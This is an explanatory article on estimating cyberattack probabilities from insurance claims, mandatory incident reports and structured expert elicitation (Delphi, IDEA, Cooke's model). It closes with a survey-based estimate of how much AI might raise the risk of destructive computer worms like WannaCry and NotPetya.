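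Coalition's customers became slightly less likely to suffer ransomware in 2024, but it made up a larger share of their claims. Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly* (2025) reports that their overall claim frequency fell by 7% and their ransomware frequency by 3%. Calculated back from the 2025 figures, the overall rate fell from about 1.61% to 1.50%, and the ransomware rate from 0.33% to 0.32%. Ransomware's share of claims therefore rose from 20.5% to 21.4%. Someone with only the claims would not have known that the ransomware rate had fallen.

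Martin-Vegue suggests using Verizon's figures for an organisation's own industry, size and region as a baseline, then adjusting them with evidence such as past incidents and security test results. This can help a company decide which defence to improve first, but it doesn't produce a probability. Suppose phishing causes 14% of hospital breaches, and one hospital is twice as vulnerable to phishing as its peers but otherwise average. For every 100 breaches at a typical hospital, it would have 28 from phishing and 86 from other causes. Phishing's share would rise to 25% and the hospital's total risk by 14%, but calculating its chance of a breach would still require a base rate from another source.

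### Reports required by law

A reporting law can supply that base rate if it defines who must report and what counts as an incident. The United States has been preparing a broad scheme since the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

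These duties need a final rule, which CISA has repeatedly delayed. It published a proposal in April 2024 and later aimed to finish the rule by May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains that a lapse in government funding then forced CISA to postpone public meetings planned for March and April. CISA held meetings in June, and in July it expected to finish in September. On 4 September, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) still said the final rule "may finally be taking shape".

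The scheme would help to estimate a base rate mainly by supplying a denominator. *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026* puts the number of organisations covered at over 300,000. If they filed 3,000 reports in a year, each about a different victim, the reported rate would be 1%. If two-thirds of incidents went unreported, as Ali and Hicks suggest may happen under the comparable British regulations, the true rate would be 3%.

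The rate would also depend on the event definition. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) notes complaints that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents.

Ransom payments are easier to define, but estimating the number of attacks from them requires knowing the share of victims who pay. Only 14% of ransomware victims in Coalition's data paid in 2025, compared with 31% in Verizon's. If organisations reported 300 payments, that would imply about 2,140 attacks at Coalition's rate and about 970 at Verizon's.

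In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, which roughly means important to investors. The list of companies provides a clear denominator, and each filing names the victim, so an analyst can remove duplicates and calculate rates by industry. But a $5 million loss could be material to a small company and trivial to a large one, so the filings cannot show how often companies suffer a loss above a fixed amount, only how often they disclose incidents that matter to their investors.

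American insurers already file mandatory reports that include a denominator. State regulators require them to give the number of cyber policies in force and the number of claims, which NAIC adds up. For 2024 it publishes the claims closed under each type of policy and their share of all claims reported, from which the frequencies can be calculated:

| Type of policy | Policies in force | Claims reported | Claims per 100 policies |
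|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.82 million | 30,100 | 1.7 |
| Excess | 144,000 | 14,700 | 10.2 |
| Endorsement | 2.41 million | 2,100 | 0.09 |
| All | 4.37 million | 46,900 | 1.1 |

A primary policy pays first, an excess policy pays only after the cover below it runs out, and an endorsement adds some cyber cover to another kind of policy. The overall frequency of 1.1 is a poor estimate for any of the three. Endorsements often provide very limited cover. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) puts their average premium at $151, against $2,287 for primary policies. Excess policies have a high frequency partly because a company may notify every insurer covering it about the same incident. Insurers paid 514 of the 11,316 excess claims they closed.

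The primary rate of 1.7 is the most useful of these and is close to Coalition's 1.54%, but it includes claims on which the insurer paid nothing. Insurers paid 35% of the primary claims they closed, so if the open claims turn out similarly, there are about 0.6 paid claims per 100 policies.

The same data cast doubt on Coalition's statement that its customers had 73% fewer claims than the industry average in 2024. Coalition's rate that year was about 1.5%, so for the statement to be true, the average would have to be around 5.5%, more than three times NAIC's primary rate. Coalition may have used a different group of companies or counted claims differently, but the 73% figure is not a reliable measure of how much its services reduce risk.

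NAIC's figures don't give a reliable trend for 2024 either. Reported claims rose by almost 40% although the number of policies barely changed, while Coalition's claim frequency fell by 7%. NAIC changed its reporting form that year, removing identity theft and separating excess policies from primary ones, which could have changed what insurers counted.

### Why better-defended companies can seem less safe

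A group's base rate is only a starting point for estimating one company's risk, because that company may have better or worse defences than average. Adjusting for defences is difficult because companies with more security often have more recorded incidents. For example, Coalition's large customers have more resources to contain attacks than its small ones, but they claim nearly five times as often.

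Woods and Böhme explain such results with a causal model in a separate *SoK* (2021). The model treats security as a latent factor, which researchers can't measure directly and must infer from indicators such as how quickly a company installs software updates. Rates of compromise also depend on threat (the attackers a company faces) and exposure (how much it has that they could attack). A bank with valuable accounts attracts more attacks and so spends more on security. If a study ignores the attacks, the spending appears to cause the breaches. They show how simple comparisons produce this false result for both security spending and software updates.

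Suppose 1,000 companies face a high threat and 1,000 a low one, and strong security halves the risk in each group:

| Threat | Security | Companies | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| High | Weak | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Low | Strong | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Low | Weak | 800 | 2% | 16 |

Overall, the companies with strong security have 82 breaches per 1,000 companies, and those with weak security have 56. The stronger group looks worse because 80% of its companies face a high threat.

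To correct for this, an analyst compares companies that face the same threat, then averages the results using the threat levels of the whole population:

P(breach with strong security) = Σ P(breach | strong security, threat level) × P(threat level)

Half of the companies face each threat level, so the result for strong security is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The same calculation gives 11% for weak security, which recovers the true effect. With real data, the analyst would also have to adjust for exposure, usually with a regression, because each combination of threat and exposure would contain too few companies to compare directly.

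Industry alone is not a good enough measure of threat and exposure. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure*, a study by a security vendor, found large differences in both among organisations in the same industry. Woods and Böhme found that security explains more of the variation in compromise once studies account for threat and exposure, especially when they use several indicators of security. A single indicator can easily mislead. A large security budget, for example, may result from a recent breach, so analysts should measure defences before the period in which they count incidents.

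The same problem affects estimates of how much a particular weakness matters. Coalition found that companies whose login page for a virtual private network (VPN), used for remote access, was visible on the public internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. Large companies, which claim more often, may also be more likely to have such a page. Suppose 10% of companies are large, and 50% of large companies and 10% of small ones have a visible login page. At Coalition's claim rates for large and small customers, companies with the page would claim 1.9 times as often as the rest even if the page had no effect on risk. An analyst should compare companies of similar size before using the full factor of three or four in a model.

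Comparing companies with the same threat and exposure would not correct for differences in detection. If 4% of well-defended companies and 6% of poorly defended ones are breached, but the first group notices 90% of breaches and the second only 50%, the recorded rates are 3.6% and 3%. Using events that victims can hardly miss, such as ransomware that stops operations, would reduce this error.

Insurers are well placed to make these corrections because they ask companies about their defences before an incident and have records of customers that never claim.

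## How experts are asked, weighted and checked

Analysts turn to experts when claims, surveys and other records aren't enough to answer their question. Sometimes there is no record of a comparable event. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on a cyberattack that would cut off electricity to around 100 million people for about a week. Such an attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. One or two past cases narrow the estimate only a little. If an event has happened once in 20 years, the 95% interval for its yearly rate runs from about 0.1% to 28%. Experts can also help when the record is good but conditions have since changed.

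Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise using expert judgement only when other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of collecting more. By that standard, an insurer has no reason to ask experts how many of its customers claimed last year, but it might ask them how much AI will change that number by 2028.

### Delphi studies and the IDEA protocol

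In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, usually with written reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest, and the reasons help expose misunderstandings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led Delphi study of 24 risks from AI. Experts gave ratings in September 2025, then saw charts of the previous answers in each of two further rounds in October and November.

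The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a moderated discussion. Experts investigate the question alone and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows them how their estimates compare and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, whereas under SHELF, an alternative protocol, they work together to settle on one distribution.

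Under IDEA, experts give four answers for each quantity. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical researchers, lists them in the usual order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The confidence must be between 50% and 100%.

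Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level, often 80%:

lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

upper limit = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

Suppose an expert estimates that 5 of 200 hospitals will suffer a ransomware attack next year, with a lowest value of 2, a highest value of 12 and 60% confidence in that range. The rescaled range runs from 1 to about 14. If the expert thinks that is too wide, they can narrow it in the second round. Although the confidence level is changed in rescaling, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that people are less overconfident when they have to state their own level.

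The hospital question asks for a count, so its range is easy to interpret. A range around the probability of a single event is harder to interpret, because the event will either happen or not, and neither outcome can show that its probability was between 5% and 15%. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies wherever possible, such as how many hospitals out of 200 similar ones. For a true one-off event, they would still ask for a lowest and highest probability, because this may make experts think harder about their best estimate. They would use only the best estimate in the analysis. They acknowledge that researchers have not tested this benefit enough.

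### A test with known outcomes

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 14 questions about future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish a survey would find. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and later compared the estimates with the outcomes for 13 of the questions. They could not check the other one because the method of collecting data on stranded turtles changed during the study.

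Of the 76 participants, 58 completed the second round, and 44 of those changed at least one best estimate. Overall accuracy improved for 36 of the 44. The averages of six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after. Averaging all 58 people gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine.

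Some of the improvement came from clarifying what the questions meant. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute search, then realised the mistake and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Cybersecurity questions are also easy to misread. In an IDEA discussion, someone could have asked whether Sophos' phrase "hit by ransomware" included attacks that failed.

The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gains may have come just from thinking again. It also found no useful way to pick the best experts in advance. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their colleagues had recommended.

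### Cooke's classical model

A test might identify good judges if credentials don't. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer seed questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For example, a ransomware panel might estimate last year's number of ransom demands in a police dataset that is not yet public. The model then weights each expert by their performance on these questions.

For each seed, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N seeds, expected shares p and observed shares s, the mismatch is

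T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least T by chance. The model takes this probability from a standard statistical distribution, chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the results fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that they fit badly.

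Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, or how concentrated the expert's estimates are. For one question, it is

I = Σ p ln(p / r)

where r is each bin's share of the full range of plausible values. The analyst averages I over all the seeds. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and an expert whose C is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

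In this invented example, two experts answer ten seeds, all on a scale from 0 to 100. (Normally the scale for each question extends slightly beyond the experts' values and the true answer.)

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch T | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration C | 0.83 | 0.10 |
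| Informativeness I | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

Expert A's ranges contain the true value eight times out of ten and expert B's only six times, but B keeps a substantial weight because B's ranges are much narrower. If A gives an attack a 10% chance and B gives it 30%, the weighted average is about 18%, compared with 20% if both experts count equally.

A few more misses can change the weights sharply. If two more true answers had fallen outside B's ranges, one on each side, B's calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and B's weight to 1%. The weighted average would then be close to A's estimate of 10%. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, while informativeness usually varies much less, so the weights tend to depend mostly on calibration.

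### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The usual alternative is to give each of n experts a weight of 1/n. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, note that equal weights avoid any uncertainty about what the weights should be.

Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. They also beat using only the best-scoring expert in most cases, and scored highest of the three methods in 27. The same paper objects that the comparison measured success by calibration times informativeness, which is what Cooke's weights reward. It also objects that the weights were tested on the same seeds used to set them, so the comparison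 couldn't show whether they would work on new questions.

Hemming and colleagues cite a larger review of 73 studies in support of performance weights. Both sets of studies come from a database at Delft University of Technology, so the review does not independently confirm the original result.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different measure, the log-score, which rewards an expert for giving a high probability to what turned out to be true. It tested a new Bayesian method of combining experts' judgments on data from 45 Delft studies. The new method had a 99.9% probability of a better average score than equal weights, but only a 66% probability of a better one than Cooke's weights. This suggests, indirectly, that Cooke's weights also do better than equal weights on a measure that isn't based on Cooke's own formula.

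Calleo's simulations allow a fairer test on new questions. In each simulation, eight simulated experts answered 20 seeds and then 40 other questions. Weights based on C × I with no cut-off reduced the error by 16–19% compared with equal weights. Cooke's full method chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seeds. Its results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse, because it put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and so lost much of the benefit of having a panel. Even the better result depends on the simulations' assumption that experts who are biased or overconfident on the seeds have the same faults on the new questions. This may not hold for real experts, since someone who is good at estimating last year's ransomware count may still be bad at judging what AI will change.

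The calibration score also treats the seeds as independent, but if all of them are ransomware counts for different countries in the same year, one unexpected surge could make an expert wrong on most of them. Calleo estimated this effect in three panels from the Delft database, including one on political violence and one on terrorism, which are probably closer to cyberattacks than most of the database's subjects. In the political violence study, 21 seeds gave about as much information as 11 independent ones, and in the terrorism study, 18 gave about as much as 13. These numbers depend on how the model measures the similarity between seeds. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent seeds.

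The political violence panel also shows that the method helps little when all the experts do badly. All 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the optimised weights gave 98% of the influence to the least badly calibrated of them.

A cybersecurity panel can use C × I weights without a cut-off if it has plenty of relevant seed questions from different years and kinds of attack. Equal weights are safer if it has only a few closely related seed questions. Publishing the results under both schemes would show readers whether the choice matters.

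### Common errors and their remedies

Experts are usually overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. In the 45 Delft studies that Calleo analysed, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Related seeds probably exaggerate the problem, but the share would still have been 53% if the seeds in every study had provided only half as much information as their number suggests. In the reef study, men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and women's did 81% of the time, partly because the women gave wider ranges.

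Like the four-part question, practice is a remedy for overconfidence, and most protocols recommend training experts before the real questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest starting with something unrelated, such as the temperature at noon the next day. A company could test whether such training helps its security staff by training half of them and then asking everyone the same questions about future events. Each half would have to give about 240 independent answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 69% to 80% in how often the ranges contain the truth.

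Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Participants in the reef study changed their best estimates on a median of only three of the 13 questions after seeing other people's answers. The usual remedies are to ask for the lowest and highest values before the best estimate, collect first estimates in private and leave out unnecessary background figures. Leaving out a relevant base rate would be a mistake, so a facilitator can ask for a first estimate, show the base rate and then ask for a revision.

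Experts who rely on the same sources also tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error for n experts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

When experts' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging ten experts reduces the variance to a tenth of σ². When ρ is 0.5, ten experts reduce it only to 0.55σ², and even a thousand would do no better than two independent ones. If everyone on a panel has read the latest Verizon report, adding more of its readers will not help much. The usual remedy is to recruit people with different backgrounds, such as investigators, insurers and hospital IT managers. Hanea and colleagues find support for groups of five to 12. Asking experts to list their sources also helps, because an analyst can then see whether the panel's estimate is independent of the data it will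 be combined with.

People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing experts at random from a list where possible, and recording why people decline so that organisers can judge whether the reasons are related to those people's views.

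Some panels add superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, as a check on specialists. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. Superforecasters are sometimes the more pessimistic group. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with the experts' median of 62%.

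### A forecast of reported losses

That survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute runs to collect regular forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts each month that events can prove wrong. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about financial losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030:

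| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would be $93 billion or more.

These medians are lower than recent growth would suggest. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The slow scenario implies growth of about 14% a year until 2031, and the rapid one about 22%. If losses kept growing at 27%, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, compared with the median of $70 billion in the rapid scenario. The median expert therefore expects growth to slow even if AI improves rapidly. That may be right, since few series double every three years for long.

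The forecast also measures something different from the probability of a cyberattack on an organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, which leaves only about $3 billion for all other cybercrime. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, puts losses from cryptocurrency scams alone at $11.36 billion. Losses could therefore double because more people fell for investment scams, even if ransomware became rarer. They could also rise because more victims complained to the FBI, which received over a million complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before.

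Despite these limits, the FBI's yearly report provides a clear way to check forecasts. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) used the same data for an earlier question, whether losses in 2022 would reach $9 billion. Forecasting closed at the end of that year, and the answer depended on the report due the following spring. The total was $10.3 billion, so forecasters who had given higher probabilities were more accurate.

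The institute's forecasts will be harder to check because they are conditional on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The FBI should publish the total for 2026 in 2027, but nobody will know which forecast for 2026 applies until that pace is clear. Only the forecasts for the scenario closest to reality can then be scored.

### A probability of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities of much more extreme outcomes. For each of the 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Experts gave "weapons & cyberattacks" an average 21% probability of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 15.1–27.5%). The average fell to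 12% in a scenario where governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

The 21% covers cyberattacks together with autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The experts didn't give separate figures for each, so the 21% can't be used as the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. One expert could have given a high probability because of engineered diseases and another because of attacks on power grids.

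The confidence interval covers only sampling error, and the average can hide a split among the experts. If 80 experts say 5% and 20 say 85%, the average is 21%, but the median is 5%. The researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, so it would be useful to include the median too.

Experts may also have had different outcomes in mind. After pilot tests, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The answers also depend on whether experts add losses together. Even in the slow scenario, the institute's medians imply that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will total more than $150 billion from 2026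 to 2030, if losses don't fall between the forecast years. An expert who added up the share of these losses due to AI could reach $100 billion without any single disaster, while one who pictured a single attack would need an event far larger than any on record.

The institute's panel provides a rough comparison. Its experts put the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at one in four. It is unclear from the wording whether this assumes that such an event happens by 2050. If so, the overall probability is about 16%. Otherwise it is 25%. Both figures cover every kind of AI-caused event, including those with as few as 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a similar probability to much worse harm from just one of 24 categories, over a slightly shorter period. The two panels therefore disagree far more than they appear to, although some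 of the difference could arise because the Delphi study also counted damage to democracy and privacy.

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, within a factor of ten. That is a weak check on a probability of 21%, since a forecast of 2.1% would count as consistent with it.

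### What a checkable definition changes

The Delphi organisers could make their question checkable by asking for the probability that a single cyberattack between 2027 and 2031 meets two conditions: a named insurer estimates its losses at more than $100 billion, and a named agency finds that AI played an essential part. Experts would then be estimating the same event, and readers could compare their answers with the outcome. The answer would probably be far below 21%, because the new question leaves out other weapons, other kinds of harm and losses added up over many attacks. One outcome would still be little evidence of the experts' calibration, so a panel should also answer questions about smaller attacks that happen every year.

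The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked a question of this smaller kind when it invited people to forecast how many ransomware victims the website Data Breaches Digest would report for August 2025. It explained where on the site to find the number. The question drew 412 forecasts from 122 people and had an answer a week after it closed. The background information included the site's counts for the previous three Augusts (198, 398 and 449), which gave forecasters a useful base rate. It also included a prediction that ransomware would cost the world $275 billion by 2031, which didn't help them estimate a monthly count and could have anchored their forecasts.

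A question can have a clear rule for its answer and still measure the wrong thing. This one counted only publicly named victims, so a forecaster who expected more ransomware attacks that August could have been right to predict a lower count if more victims were likely to pay early enough to avoid being named.

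## A survey on the risk of destructive computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. The two most expensive worms of recent years also made victims' data unusable. WannaCry, which North Korea released in May 2017, infected about 230,000 computers. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine a month later, infected roughly 670,000 around the world. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti estimated how likely another such worm is and how much AI could increase the risk. They relied partly on a survey of experts because there are so few past cases.

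### Two precedents in one year

WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 that damaged data on a large scale and cost at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti put the yearly chance of such a worm at about 13%, although two events in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 give a yearly rate closer to 12%. Because there were so few events, the 95% interval for the yearly rate is wide, from about 1.4% to 42%.

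The two worms were not independent events, because both used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that the Shadow Brokers group leaked in April 2017. Only one of the 17 years had a worm of this kind, which gives a yearly chance of 6%. The rate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2002 gives 8%, and counting from 2018 gives zero.

The rate of early worms is a poor guide to today's risk. Only four of the 17 major worms listed by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer damaged data, and 13 of the 17 date from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti believe that the decline after 2004 is real, because software companies improved their defences in response to the early worms. For example, a change to the default settings of Windows XP in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. The early rate does show that many lone hackers released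 worms when they were able to.

### What the worms cost

Johansmeyer's list includes a worm only if a public source blamed it for more than $800 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti distrust these figures, as does Johansmeyer. The sources don't explain how they calculated the figures, and some of the figures came from consultancies that may have gained from exaggerating. The list puts damage from SoBig, a 2003 worm, at $65 billion, but estimates at a congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. When sources disagreed, Johansmeyer chose the highest figure, because he wanted to show that even on the highest estimates, cyber risk is lower than many people claim. This choice suits his argument but makes the list unsuitable for estimating expected losses.

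For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explains its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Those researchers added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared firms further down the supply chain with similar unaffected firms and found $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

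Four-fifths of that total is revenue lost by firms that the worm didn't hit directly. If rivals gained half of those lost sales, the loss to the whole economy was about $5.5 billion in 2017 dollars. The study also left out governments and Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine would raise the total to roughly $17 billion.

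Halstead and Righetti also tried a less reliable method, starting from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. That works out at about $1,100 per infection. Scaling the cost up for richer countries gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. Halstead and Righetti relied more on the academic study and settled on about $10 billion.

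The evidence for WannaCry's cost is weaker still. Applying NotPetya's cost per infection gives about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. Scaling up an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals gives around $1 billion, the figure they use in their summary. But Britain's health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million, about 15 times the £6 million estimate.

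Because of these uncertainties, the survey's main question, which was about a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, has either one precedent or none. WannaCry falls below that threshold. NotPetya reaches it if the damage was $12.4 billion or $17 billion, but not if it was $2.6 billion. The $9.1 billion estimate reaches it only after adjustment for inflation.

A future worm could be much worse. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after about seven hours. Halstead and Righetti use a simple model in which nothing slows the worm, and calculate total damage of $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after 13. They reject the highest figures because defenders would have reacted and a company that has already shut down loses little from further infections. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated $85 billion to $193 billion for three imagined worm attacks. Halstead and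 Righetti use $150 billion, based on these scenarios, as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

### How the survey worked

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters responded again, but only four experts did. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

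Respondents received a 16-page draft as background and considered two scenarios. In the baseline scenario, AI does not improve further. In the AI scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best models enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. The report uses this term for a very powerful attack tool that works on widely used software without any action by the victim. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the models and that they have no safeguards. The difference in risk between the two scenarios is the AI uplift, the increase that comes from attackers' use of AI.

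This was not a Delphi study, because respondents didn't see or discuss one another's answers.

### Estimates for 2026

The direct questions, which only the first wave answered, gave these medians:

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
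| The same, AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The baseline probabilities in the table are those for the AI scenario divided by the factors of increase that Halstead and Righetti report, 3.5 for experts and 3 for superforecasters. Counting NotPetya as one precedent in 17 years gives 6%, which is close to the superforecasters' 5% and about half the experts' 12%.

The uncertainty is large. Halstead and Righetti convert the baseline probabilities into a yearly expected loss from the first such worm, assuming it would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The median is $2.4 billion for experts, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion, and $990 million for superforecasters, with an interval from $110 million to $7.8 billion.

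The forecasts of total damage are much harder to reconcile with history. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, an average of roughly $650 million a year since 2009. The experts' baseline median is 23 times that figure and the superforecasters' is 15 times. Halstead and Righetti find both medians implausible.

The way the survey calculated total damage probably explains much of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage. The researchers multiplied each probability by the damage, added up the results and let respondents adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the damage is taken as the middle of that range, $5.5 trillion, this adds $5.5 billion to the expected damage, equal to more than half of the $10 billion median. A probability of 0.01% would add only $550 million, but people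 have little basis for choosing between 0.1% and 0.01%.

### Building the estimate from its parts

Halstead and Righetti also broke the risk into parts, much as the FAIR method does for ordinary attacks. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the probability that its members could create a data-damaging worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to release it that year. If the result for each class is p, the chance of at least one attack is

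P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying P by the damage gives the expected loss from the first worm. The model excludes later worms because the first could inspire imitators or lead to better defences. Respondents estimated capability and willingness in the survey's second wave, but Halstead and Righetti themselves supplied the damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion.

Putting the median answers into the formula gives a baseline chance of about 38% a year for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti's own medians give about 4%. These figures are rough because they use only the medians, whereas the researchers ran simulations that accounted for the uncertainty in each answer.

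Comparing these results with the direct estimates requires excluding worms that cost less than $10 billion. If the damage range covers the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution, about 55% of worms would exceed $10 billion. The yearly chance of such a worm would then be about 21% for experts and 14% for superforecasters, well above the 12% and 5% they gave directly. Four experts dropped out between the waves, which may explain part of the difference for that group, but the number of superforecasters did not change, and their estimate nearly tripled.

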